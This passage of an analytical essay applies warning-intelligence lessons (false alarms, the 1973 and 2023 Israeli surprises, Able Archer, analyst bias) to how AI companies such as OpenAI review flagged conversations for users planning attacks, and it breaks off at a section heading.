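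Reading a flagged conversation for five minutes is itself a response to a warning. It takes far less work than a police visit, so it can be worth doing even when only 1 flag in 10,000 is real. But a million of these reviews take about 83,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 46 people.

The result depends heavily on whether the reviewers' errors are independent of the first stage's. The two stages may make the same mistake because both read the same words. If the reviewers kept every false flag, the share of real cases would stay at about 1 in 10,000. If they kept 20 percent of the false flags instead of 1 percent, the 94 real cases would sit among about 200,000 false ones. The share would then be about 0.05 percent, too low to justify acting even when the loss is 999 times the cost. New evidence, such as a record of what the person has bought, would usually help more than a second reading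 of the same conversation.

The reviewers also cannot find a planner whom the filter missed, because they never see that planner's conversation. The filter alone misses 1 of the 100 planners, and the two stages together miss about 6. They would miss more if attackers learned to phrase their requests innocently.

The base rate is the least certain figure, because nobody knows how many users are planning an attack. With 1,000 planners instead of 100, about 8.6 percent of the cases that survive review would be real, and acting would be right at either ratio of loss to cost. With only 10 planners, the share would drop to about 0.09 percent, and acting would be wrong at both ratios. Even a company that had carefully measured its filter's errors might therefore not know whether enough of the cases were real to justify acting.

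### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

The rule treats each alarm as a separate event, but people remember earlier alarms and may respond less to the next one. This is known as the cry-wolf effect. Grabo considered it a real hazard and wrote that the more seemingly false warnings a service has issued, the more likely officials are to doubt or ignore the last, valid one. That had happened to the French and the Dutch by May 1940, after Hitler had postponed his attack many times.

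In laboratory experiments collected in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect by warning participants of an electric shock. In one version, three successive warnings led up to the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz also varied the pace of the warnings and the stated probability of the shock, and tried to restore lost credibility by explaining why an earlier alarm had been false.

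The experiments showed that a cancelled threat reduced people's fear of the next one. Breznitz treated fear and protective behavior as separate results, since a less frightened person may still take cover. The effect is probably stronger in the laboratory than for a hazard without intent, such as a tornado, because a participant whose shock never arrives has good reason to suspect that the experimenter is bluffing.

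Tornado warnings provide a test outside the laboratory. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. The effect of false alarms was about as large as that of giving people more notice. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties just by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, or the reverse, which suggests that their threshold for issuing warnings was already about right.

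Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 weather events, each within about a month, to ask what they did when they heard the warning, which casualty figures do not show. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that an increase of 10 percentage points in the ratio was associated with roughly 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action.

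The same interviews cast doubt on the usual explanation, that people stop responding because they notice too many false alarms. Most of the counties had a false alarm ratio above 50 percent, but about 65 percent of the respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. In the full statistical model, a county's actual ratio did not predict how frequent its residents believed false alarms were, and those beliefs did not predict whether they took shelter.

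Lim and colleagues later found no cry-wolf effect. In the summer of 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. About 87 or 88 percent of the tornado warnings in a typical respondent's county had been false over the previous five years, but respondents put the figure at 39 percent on average. The actual percentage of false warnings did not predict whether respondents had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 38 percent said they would second-guess future warnings.

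Neither the telephone survey nor the online surveys settle the matter. Only 11 percent of the people in the telephone sample responded, and the online surveys relied on volunteers to report what they remembered doing in an earlier storm. Counties with many false alarms may also differ from other counties in ways that affect whether people take shelter. Experiments avoid this last problem because researchers assign the false alarms at random.

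In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting had a cost, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a large penalty, so the task was a version of the rule for acting. A computer advised them, sometimes giving false alarms. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved participants' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

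*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a similar result from a British online experiment. Participants received 500 points in each of ten imaginary seasons and were asked how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, one group had an accurate forecasting system, in which about 28 percent of warnings were expected to be false. A second group had a system prone to false alarms, with about 57 percent expected to be false. The second group then paid less than the first for protection after a warning. A third group, whose system often missed extreme seasons, paid more, whether or not there had been a warning. All these effects were small compared with that of the probability stated in the forecast.

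People may also tire of accurate alerts. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, tracked the movements of 17 million mobile devices around more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. A working paper from the same project, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, reports that civilians moved quickly to shelter at first but responded less as the war went on. The quality of the alerts did not explain the decline, which was greatest after people had lived under a long state of emergency. The paper estimates that the public's response prevented 35 to 45 percent of casualties, and that a sustained response could have prevented another 8 to 15 percent later in the war.

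The cry-wolf effect is probably real, then, but smaller and less reliable than in the fable. It can still raise the threshold for acting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed attack a loss of 500. Each false alarm makes people 2 percent less likely to respond to the next real warning, and there is a 10 percent chance that a real attack comes before they forget. The expected future loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × 500, or 1 unit, which brings the total loss from the false alarm to 2 units. The threshold roughly doubles, from 0.2 percent to 0.4 percent. This is a good reason to drop the weakest warnings, but not to wait until an attack is probable.

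None of these studies tested intelligence warnings, which go to a few officials who may remember every false alarm and who was responsible for it.

### Israel's alert of spring 1973

In April 1973 Israeli leaders received reports, some from a well-placed Egyptian source, that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war very unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, and Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, were more worried, and the army began an alert called Blue-White that lasted until August. The army sped up forming new units and moved equipment closer to the front lines. Egypt did not attack during the alert, and published estimates of its cost start at about $10 million.

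Zeira's reputation rose and Elazar's suffered, although the outcome did not show that Elazar had been wrong. The two men could have agreed on the probability of war and still disagreed about the alert. If Zeira's "very unlikely" meant 5 percent, the alert was worthwhile as long as it could prevent a loss more than 19 times its cost. For a small country that needed time to mobilize its reserves, this was a reasonable bet. Israeli leaders nevertheless gave Zeira's next reassurance more weight, and in October Egypt and Syria attacked.

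Historians still disagree about whether Egypt intended to attack in May. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, wrote in his 1978 memoir that he had not intended to go to war then and had staged preparations to mislead the Israelis. In another account he said he had planned an attack for May and postponed it because of a coming American-Soviet summit. Egyptian planners had listed May among several suitable times. A third possibility is that Sadat saw the Israeli preparations and decided to wait.

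There is little evidence that the Israeli alert deterred Egypt, though a leader who had been deterred would have little reason to admit it. Egypt's planning best fits a postponement for diplomatic reasons. If so, the spring warning was correct when Israel received it, and the alert was not a mistake, though it did not cause the delay.

Grabo observed that a government can rarely prove that a good forecast averted a disaster. If an alert deters an attack, the record shows a warning and no attack, just as it would if there had never been any danger. The warning service may then mistake its success for a false alarm and raise its threshold for issuing alerts. An AI company that closes a suspicious account will have the same difficulty, because the user may never have planned an attack, may have given up, or may have moved to another company's chatbot.

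### RYAN and Able Archer

Blue-White cost Israel money and may have made it less alert. An alert can also frighten the other side into attacking. Grabo warned that a large mobilization might deter an undecided adversary but might instead provoke a preemptive strike, and that in a nuclear crisis the fear of provoking war could outweigh the fear of surprise. C may then be as large as L. If a mistaken response would start the war that the warning was about, the threshold is at least one half. Evidence that would easily justify dispersing a fleet is therefore far too weak to justify launching missiles.

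The Soviet Union built a warning program under these conditions. In 1981 the KGB, its main intelligence service, began Operation RYAN, named after the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. KGB officers abroad were to look for signs that the United States and its NATO allies were preparing a surprise nuclear strike. Much of what is known about the early years comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain.

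In February 1983 Moscow sent the KGB's London office a list of things to watch, including how many lights were on at night in government buildings and whether the authorities were buying more blood from donors. British donors are not paid, so there were no purchases or prices to track. By 1984 the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators. Many were ambiguous, since ministries, for example, work late for many reasons, and the list was of little use without a record of how often each sign normally appeared. According to Gordievsky, officers who did not believe an attack was coming still reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Headquarters could then take the number of reports as confirmation of its fears.

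Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad in 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. On 26 September a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a malfunction, partly because a real first strike would have used far more than five. He was right. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

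From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet forces placed some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Whether Soviet leaders seriously feared an attack has been in dispute ever since.

American intelligence agencies jointly concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, and that Soviet talk of war was mostly an effort to influence Western opinion. A 1990 review for the president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, argued that this judgment had been far too confident. At least some Soviet leaders may have taken the danger seriously, according to the review, and the United States might unknowingly have come close to a nuclear confrontation.

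The historian Simon Miles disputed this in 2020, using eastern European archives and interviews. He argued that RYAN was still being built in 1983, that Soviet commanders were familiar with NATO's yearly exercises, and that Soviet leaders showed no sign of panic. His case is persuasive against the most dramatic versions of the story but less conclusive about the risk, because a government that doubts an attack is coming can still put aircraft on alert as a precaution, which the other side then counts as an indicator of attack.

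In 1983, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of American air forces in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert level in response. If American aircraft had gone on alert too, Soviet officers would have had much stronger evidence of war preparations to report than lighted windows. The 1990 review called his decision fortunate but poorly informed, because he had not known how unusual the Soviet activity was.

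## How do analysts' expectations distort ambiguous evidence?

The KGB counted lighted windows because Moscow already suspected that an attack was coming. Israeli intelligence made the opposite mistake in the autumn of 1973, when its analysts were so sure Egypt would not attack that they explained away an army massing on the Suez Canal. In both cases, people let a belief about the adversary shape which evidence they chose and how they interpreted it, when they should have used that evidence to test the belief.

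Expectations first distort the evidence during collection, because no intelligence service can watch everything and so it looks where it expects the signs to appear. A service that expects a war to begin with air strikes will photograph airfields. It will soon have many reports on bombers and few on bridging equipment, and analysts may then take the shortage of reports on bridging equipment as a reason not to worry about a river crossing.

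Analysts' expectations also affect how they read the evidence they collect. An analyst who thinks an attack is unlikely is right to want a lot of evidence before changing their mind, because the starting odds are low. But it is a mistake to count those low odds again when judging the strength of each new sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of an attack start at 1 to 50, and four independent signs arrive, each 4 times as likely before an attack as at other times. Together they multiply the odds by 256, to about 5 to 1, or 84 percent. A second analyst starts from the same odds but finds an innocent explanation for each sign, treats it as only 1.2 times as likely before an attack, and ends at about 1 to 24, or 4 percent.

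The second analyst may never notice the error. A single sign with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the probability from 2 percent to only about 7 percent, so the analyst is right to conclude "still unlikely" after the first sign. The error comes from setting each sign aside instead of combining it with the earlier ones.

Finally, analysts' beliefs affect what they would accept as disproof. If they have decided that an enemy will not attack without new bombers, they may take the absence of new bombers as proof that no attack is coming, whatever the infantry is doing. Analysts can guard against this by writing down in advance what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

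### Four common errors

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to discount the rest. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected to the United States in 1964. Some CIA officers suspected that Moscow had sent him to mislead them and took the gaps and mistakes in his story as proof. The agency confined him for more than three years before it accepted him as genuine. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) report in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who worked on the case, concluded that American intelligence had not tried hard enough to find other explanations for the suspicious events.

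Mirror-imaging is the assumption that an adversary reasons as we do. In September 1962, an American intelligence estimate judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because the risk looked too great. The missiles were already on their way. Sherman Kent, whose office wrote the estimate, later defended its reasoning and argued that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had miscalculated. Kent may have been right, but a warning analyst also has to allow for an adversary's bad decisions.

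People in a group also tend to go along with what the others seem to think. In 1961 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President John F. Kennedy, wrote memos opposing the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, but he said little when the president's advisers met to discuss it. After the landing failed, he reproached himself for not saying more.

Hindsight bias affects people who investigate an attack afterwards. Before Richard Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were. When later asked to recall their answers, the students tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened. Members of an official inquiry are subject to the same bias because they already know which reports turned out to matter.

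### October 1973

Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and its troops held the east bank of the Suez Canal. Its military intelligence service judged the danger of war by a set of assumptions that became known as the Concept. According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the 1973 war, the Concept held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyze the main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Copple adds another condition, that Egypt would want enough Scud missiles to stop Israel from hitting back deep inside Egypt.

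The Concept was a reasonable belief when Israeli analysts adopted it. Egypt's Soviet-style military doctrine called for a war to open with heavy bombing of the enemy's air force, and Sadat had been pressing Moscow for long-range bombers. In late 1972, however, he decided to fight a limited war without them. His army would cross the canal and dig in under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and he would use the shock to restart diplomacy. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, Avi Shlaim's 1976 study of the surprise, describes an Israeli theory that the 1967 borders were so secure that any attack was bound to fail, and that this would deter Egypt. But Sadat did not need to win on the battlefield to restart diplomacy.

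The belief also shaped what intelligence Israel collected. Copple describes how Zeira, the head of military intelligence, monitored Egypt's air bases for signs that it was preparing a bombing campaign, and thought its air force could not be ready before the winter of 1973. Egypt had meanwhile concluded that it would lose too many planes to Israel's air defenses, and planned to send ground forces across the canal instead.

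By then the yearly exercises had made a mass of Egyptian troops beside the canal look normal. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilizing four divisions of reservists for that year's exercise. Copple notes that this would have been a significant warning at any other time of year. Egypt then announced publicly that it had released 20,000 reservists, and on 4 October their dismissal seemed to confirm that the exercise was ending.

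Egypt's release of 20,000 reservists should have counted for very little. An army holding a real exercise would send its reservists home afterwards, but an army using an exercise as cover could also spare that many men to make the story convincing, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. According to commission records described in The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, at least 93 percent of Egypt's officers did not know on 4 October that they were about to go to war. A captured captain or an intercepted phone call between majors would probably have supported the exercise story, because most of the army believed it.

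Some signs were harder to explain. The forces facing Israel were larger than ever before, and on 4 and 5 October Soviet aircraft evacuated the families of Soviet advisers from Egypt and Syria. The evacuation was a hard indicator and shook the analysts' confidence, but in their 5 October summary they still rated the probability of war as low, or even "lower than low".

Based on new information, Zeira reported at about 4:30 the next morning, Yom Kippur, that Egypt and Syria would attack at 6 p.m. They attacked at about 2 p.m. Israel had expected at least two days to call up its reserves, but it had a little over nine hours. About 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

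### What the Agranat Commission recommended

The commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. Analysts had clung to the Concept after it became obsolete. Zeira had given the army an absolute promise of enough notice for an orderly mobilization, without grounds for it. In the last days, his department had explained away numerous warnings as a defensive deployment in Syria and an exercise in Egypt. The commission also criticized Zeira for not using other available means of collection that might have filled important gaps. He had little reason to use them if he already believed he knew the answer.

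The promise of advance warning made the bad estimate much more dangerous. Because the army relied on that promise, nobody had drawn up a detailed plan for the regular forces to hold off Egypt and Syria by themselves. The commission thought Elazar, the chief of staff, should have recommended a partial mobilization at the start of the week and an extensive one by the morning of 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. Its view follows the old rule that commanders should prepare for what the enemy can do.

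The commission recommended removing Zeira, Elazar and Arye Shalev, the head of intelligence research, from their posts. Shalev had testified that he was prepared to reassess the Concept from time to time, but the commission checked his department's documents and found that his assessments had never departed from it. He may well have been sincere, since people find bias easier to see in others than in themselves.

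The commission also objected that only military intelligence evaluated reports from all sources, so the prime minister and cabinet saw a single assessment. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had a well-placed Egyptian source who warned of war, but its chief told the commission that the Mossad was "not a forum for assessments", according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. The commission wanted other bodies to do their own research and, according to Copple, called for more diverse views and more dissent. The Foreign Ministry set up a research department, and military intelligence created a unit to argue against its own prevailing assessment.

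### October 2023

When the Palestinian group Hamas broke through the barrier around Gaza on 7 October 2023, fifty years after the Egyptian attack, Israeli intelligence had a copy of the plan this time. Hamas fighters and others who joined them killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

Hamas began discussing a large attack after its 2014 war with Israel, according to an internal army inquiry that DW, the German broadcaster, reported in 2025. Yahya Sinwar developed the plan after he became the group's leader in Gaza in 2017, and Hamas considered carrying it out in May 2021. Israeli military intelligence did not know about the plan then, but by the following summer it had obtained a version, which it called "Jericho Wall".

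Ynetnews reports that at a General Staff meeting on 27 July 2022, Yaron Finkelman, then head of the operations division, ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but nothing came of the order. Finkelman also concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise in only a few ways, one of which was to disguise the attack as a military drill. So at least one senior officer knew that the deception of 1973 could happen again.

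Other officers doubted that Hamas would ever try. Members of Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, dismissed the plan as "aspirational", Copple writes. They thought that Hamas could not carry it out and would not risk the Israeli response that was bound to follow. In 2023 a sergeant in the unit, known publicly as V, repeatedly warned that Hamas was practicing for an invasion. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me," according to a paper by IDA, an American defense research institute. Other evidence by then included daily drone activity, explosives placed along the border and practice assaults on replicas of Israeli bases, according to an article from KCSI, an intelligence research center at King's College London.

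A committee led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed 25 army inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. Its report came out in November 2025. According to the official summary, quoted by the news agency JNS, the surprise did not come from a lack of information, and the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". Israel National News listed six causes, including a mistaken conception of Hamas, a failure to deal with the Jericho Wall plan, and poor decisions on the night of the attack. The committee also found that nobody had tracked the plan in a continuous and orderly way from August 2022 until the attack, All Israel News reported.

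Roni Numa, another retired general, has been leading a separate investigation into how the army handled the plan. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* notes that his mandate covers only military officials, not the political leadership. Three years after the attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry like Agranat's. In *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, Helm (2026) reports that critics fear the delay will lead to lost evidence and confused testimony. Hindsight bias makes the delay more harmful, because witnesses gradually forget how uncertain they were.

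The officers had fair grounds to doubt the plan, since armies write many plans they never carry out, and a captured plan shows only what an enemy has considered. But the plan was useful even to someone who thought it fanciful, because it described the steps Hamas would take. Analysts could have turned those steps into a list of indicators and checked each exercise and drone flight against it. A growing number of matches would have given them good reason to reconsider. The gap in tracking the plan therefore seems a worse failure than the initial skepticism.

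### Why the reforms of 1974 did not prevent it

The earlier reforms were meant to stop one office from imposing its view. By 2023 several organizations, including military intelligence and the Shin Bet (the domestic security service), were assessing Hamas. But most of their leaders shared the belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet, so their agreement added little evidence that the belief was correct.

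The reforms may also have faded quickly. In a report on a 1978 military operation in Lebanon, Israel's state comptroller, a former member of the Agranat Commission, concluded that conditions were the same as in 1973, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*.

*50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) argues that Israel studied the 1973 surprise for decades and still repeated it in 2023, through groupthink, contempt for the enemy, and more confidence in technology than in understanding the other side's culture. Contempt is a plausible link between the two cases, since in both, officers treated the enemy's weakness as evidence of its intentions. Hamas could kill and kidnap large numbers of people without being able to defeat the Israeli army.

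The reforms may still have helped prevent attacks that nobody knows about. But Israel adopted them because they sounded sensible, without testing whether they made assessments more accurate.

### Testing the remedies

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, a 2004 American law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques against bias. Heuer designed one of the best known, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. The analyst then adds up only the inconsistent ratings and chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

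Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) can give strange results because it ignores supporting evidence and counts only the evidence against each hypothesis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which each piece of evidence is rated from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent). Hypothesis A scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH favors B because its only negative rating is −1, compared with −2 for A, even though four of the five pieces of evidence strongly support A.

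The same three researchers tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and were told to use it. The rest could work as they liked. Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up (5, 20, 30 and 45 percent) and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. Bayes' theorem gave a correct answer, so the researchers could score the analysts' judgments.

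*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports that 36 percent of the analysts using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and 33 percent of the others picked the right tribe, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 3 of the 25 analysts using ACH took account of the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the 25 others. Neglecting base rates like these is a serious drawback for warning, where the base rate often matters most.

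Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the other. Analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which characteristics were informative, but their final answers were no more accurate.

The test was limited because the task was artificial, nobody was trying to deceive the analysts, and many of those trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as instructed. A larger study might find a small benefit, but the results of other experiments have been no more encouraging, and a method that did not help with a simple problem seems unlikely to help with a more complicated one.

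Simple arithmetic worked better. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent, which cut the average error by 35 percent. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent. Most of the gain from averaging came from canceling out random errors, since averaging randomly generated answers reduced error by a similar amount. But averaging put the tribes in a more accurate order only when the answers came from the analysts.

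### Dissent and training

Evidence suggests that real disagreement helps more than an assigned critic. In *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008), students analyzed a case alone or in groups of three. Those who worked alone or in groups with mixed views showed substantially less bias than those in groups whose members started out agreeing. The study had only nine groups, so the result is only suggestive. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a group member who sincerely disagreed stimulated more and better ideas than one playing devil's advocate. Colleagues can easily discount an objection when they know raising it is someone's job. Israel still had a devil's advocate unit when Hamas's attack surprised it in October 2023.

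Unlike ACH, training in probability has produced better results than doing nothing. Mandel and colleagues describe an earlier study in which analysts gave more coherent probabilities after learning to draw a tree of whole numbers. The analyst starts with, say, 1,000 people, splits them into attackers and others, and counts how many in each branch would show the sign. The tree makes it hard to forget the base rate. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that a short course in probabilistic reasoning improved forecasters' accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in tournaments sponsored by American intelligence. Dhami and colleagues also cite a video game that reduced confirmation bias for at least two months after a single session. These gains are modest, but the training takes little time.

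### Where bias explains less than critics suppose

Intelligence analysts can be better forecasters than their famous failures suggest. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit had made between 2005 and 2011, each with a numerical probability. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that two countries would start an offensive war within six months. Experts then determined which of the predicted events had happened. In 94 percent of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that did not.

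Judging by the published figures, always guessing the more common outcome would have been right only about 60 percent of the time, so the analysts were not just predicting that nothing would change. Their main fault was too little confidence, especially on hard or important questions. For example, events they rated at 75 percent happened more often than that. Mandel and Barnes used a fixed formula to make the forecasts more extreme, which reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

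The study excluded some forecasts as too vague to score and covered only one unit in one country. It also provides little evidence about surprise attacks, which are rare and which attackers try to conceal. An analyst could be right about 94 percent of ordinary questions and still miss every surprise attack. Even so, the results do not support the idea that analysts are generally overconfident or overlook contrary evidence. In the ACH experiment, too, most of the untrained analysts whose method could be identified had weighed evidence both for and against each hypothesis.

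Mandel and Tetlock argue that the agencies have worried too much about bias and too little about noise, the random variation between one judgment and another. In 1951 an American estimate described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When Kent asked his colleagues on the board that had approved it what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Mandel and Tetlock also point out that warning analysts against overconfidence may make them underconfident. An analyst who keeps hearing about the Concept may start to treat every exercise as preparation for an invasion.

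The Concept may have been less unusual than the commission implied. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that analysts have to choose between alternatives, and that working assumptions that sometimes prove wrong are natural and common. This helps correct for hindsight, since the Concept gave the right answer until late 1972. The case against the analysts rests on the last week before the war, when they kept finding separate excuses for several signs that did not fit. Even then, Zeira's mistake would have hurt the army much less if it had not relied on his promise.

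Agencies could find out how much of their error comes from bias and how much from noise by scoring their own forecasts, but Mandel and Irwin (2021) observe in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most agencies don't score them. Without scores, agencies learn mainly from disasters, which are not representative of their work.

### Automated analysis

AI systems could remove some of these errors. They can read material that analysts have no time for, such as the Japanese messages still untranslated on the day of Pearl Harbor. They can also apply likelihood ratios consistently across reports and include the base rate every time. Given sensible ratios, a program that kept a running total of the evidence would not have set aside each sign in October 1973 as it came in.

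In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2025) expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting but not to eliminate strategic surprise. The necessary data are often missing, corrupted, or restricted by law or classification, and an adversary can use its own AI to plant false signals. Leaders can also misunderstand or politicize an accurate assessment. Brenner's doubts about data and deception are convincing, because better reasoning cannot reveal a decision known only to a few people in Cairo or Gaza. The claim that AI cannot be relied on for judgment is less convincing, because human judgment failed in these cases too and AI systems are improving quickly.

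A system can also learn its users' mistakes. If engineers had trained a program on the Egyptian troop surges before 1973, each of which analysts had correctly labeled an exercise, it would have learned to classify surges by the canal as exercises. It would probably have labeled the October surge an exercise too. Every label in the training data was accurate, but the data contained no example of a war that began with such a surge, and Egypt had staged the routine to create the impression that surges were only exercises.

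Other labels may be wrong from the start. Suppose that in 100 past cases someone really was preparing an attack. Analysts recognized 60 of them and recorded the other 40 as harmless, because the attackers gave up or postponed and nobody learned the truth. A program that reproduces those labels perfectly will score 100 percent on a test drawn from the same records while missing 40 percent of the real cases. Israel's alert in the spring of 1973 could be mislabeled in this way, if Egypt did plan to attack and then postponed. The same problem would affect a filter that an AI company trained on its reviewers' past decisions about users.

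Averaging the answers of ten copies of one model will reduce random variation, but the copies will share any false assumption the model learned in training, much as the Israeli agencies all thought Hamas was deterred.

Past surprises are also a poor test for modern language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their training text includes many histories of 1973 and 2023, so a model that spots the coming attack in an old file may be remembering that it happened. Removing names and dates would help only a little, because the remaining facts are distinctive enough to identify the events. A fairer test would record the models' probability forecasts about future events and score them later, as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian analysts' forecasts.

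## How do AI companies judge whether a user intends an attack?

Like the analysts who watched Egypt and Hamas, employees who review flagged conversations at an AI company judge what someone means to do from ambiguous evidence, nearly all of which turns out to be harmless. Unlike most intelligence officers, they can read the suspect's own words. But the suspects are customers, and the company may know little about them beyond what they typed.

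OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published a fairly detailed account of how it judges whether a user intends an attack. One case has shaped much of this work. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user over violent content but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### From an automated flag to a referral

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems first look for signs of trouble across the whole service. Some are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, while others compare files with known harmful material or search for blocked terms. A trained employee then reads each flagged conversation in context, including the account's earlier behavior. The employee can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk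 against set criteria. Most enforcement ends with a ban, but OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people.

| Stage | What the company can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Wording and behavior across the service | Whether the user means it |
| Human review | The surrounding messages and the account's history | Unlinked accounts and chats with rival services |
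| Ban | Attempts to return that resemble the old account | What the user does elsewhere |
| Deeper investigation | Patterns over time, with advice from experts | Purchases, family life and police records |
| Referral | Whatever the police report back | Whether the person would have attacked |

Software that judges one message at a time will miss a plan spread over several weeks. For example, a user might express hatred of a colleague in one chat and ask an ordinary question about building security in another. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes that record such warning signs for a limited time and guide the chatbot's replies in later conversations.

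OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies in simulated harm-to-others cases improved by 16 percent within long conversations and by 52 percent across separate ones. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the second figure could mean a rise from 30 to 46 percent or from 60 to 91. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A small error may do little harm when a summary only makes a chatbot more careful, but it would matter much more if a reviewer relied on the summary to decide whether to call the police.

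Human review is slower. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of messages and cannot keep up. Such a backlog can delay warnings even when reviewers judge each case well.

A ban keeps a company from monitoring the user as well as from helping them. The user can open another account, go to a competitor or run a model privately. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international statement of AI safety research priorities, estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and note that people can use them without oversight. No company would flag someone planning an attack with a private model. The most careful attackers have the most reason to switch to one, so those whom companies can still see are probably less careful.

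Even a thorough investigation covers only part of a person's life. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a history of mental-health contacts with the police, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*. A referral to the police is the main way to combine that history with the conversations OpenAI held, but OpenAI's rule allowed a referral only if the conversations looked dangerous enough by themselves.

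### What the published rules require

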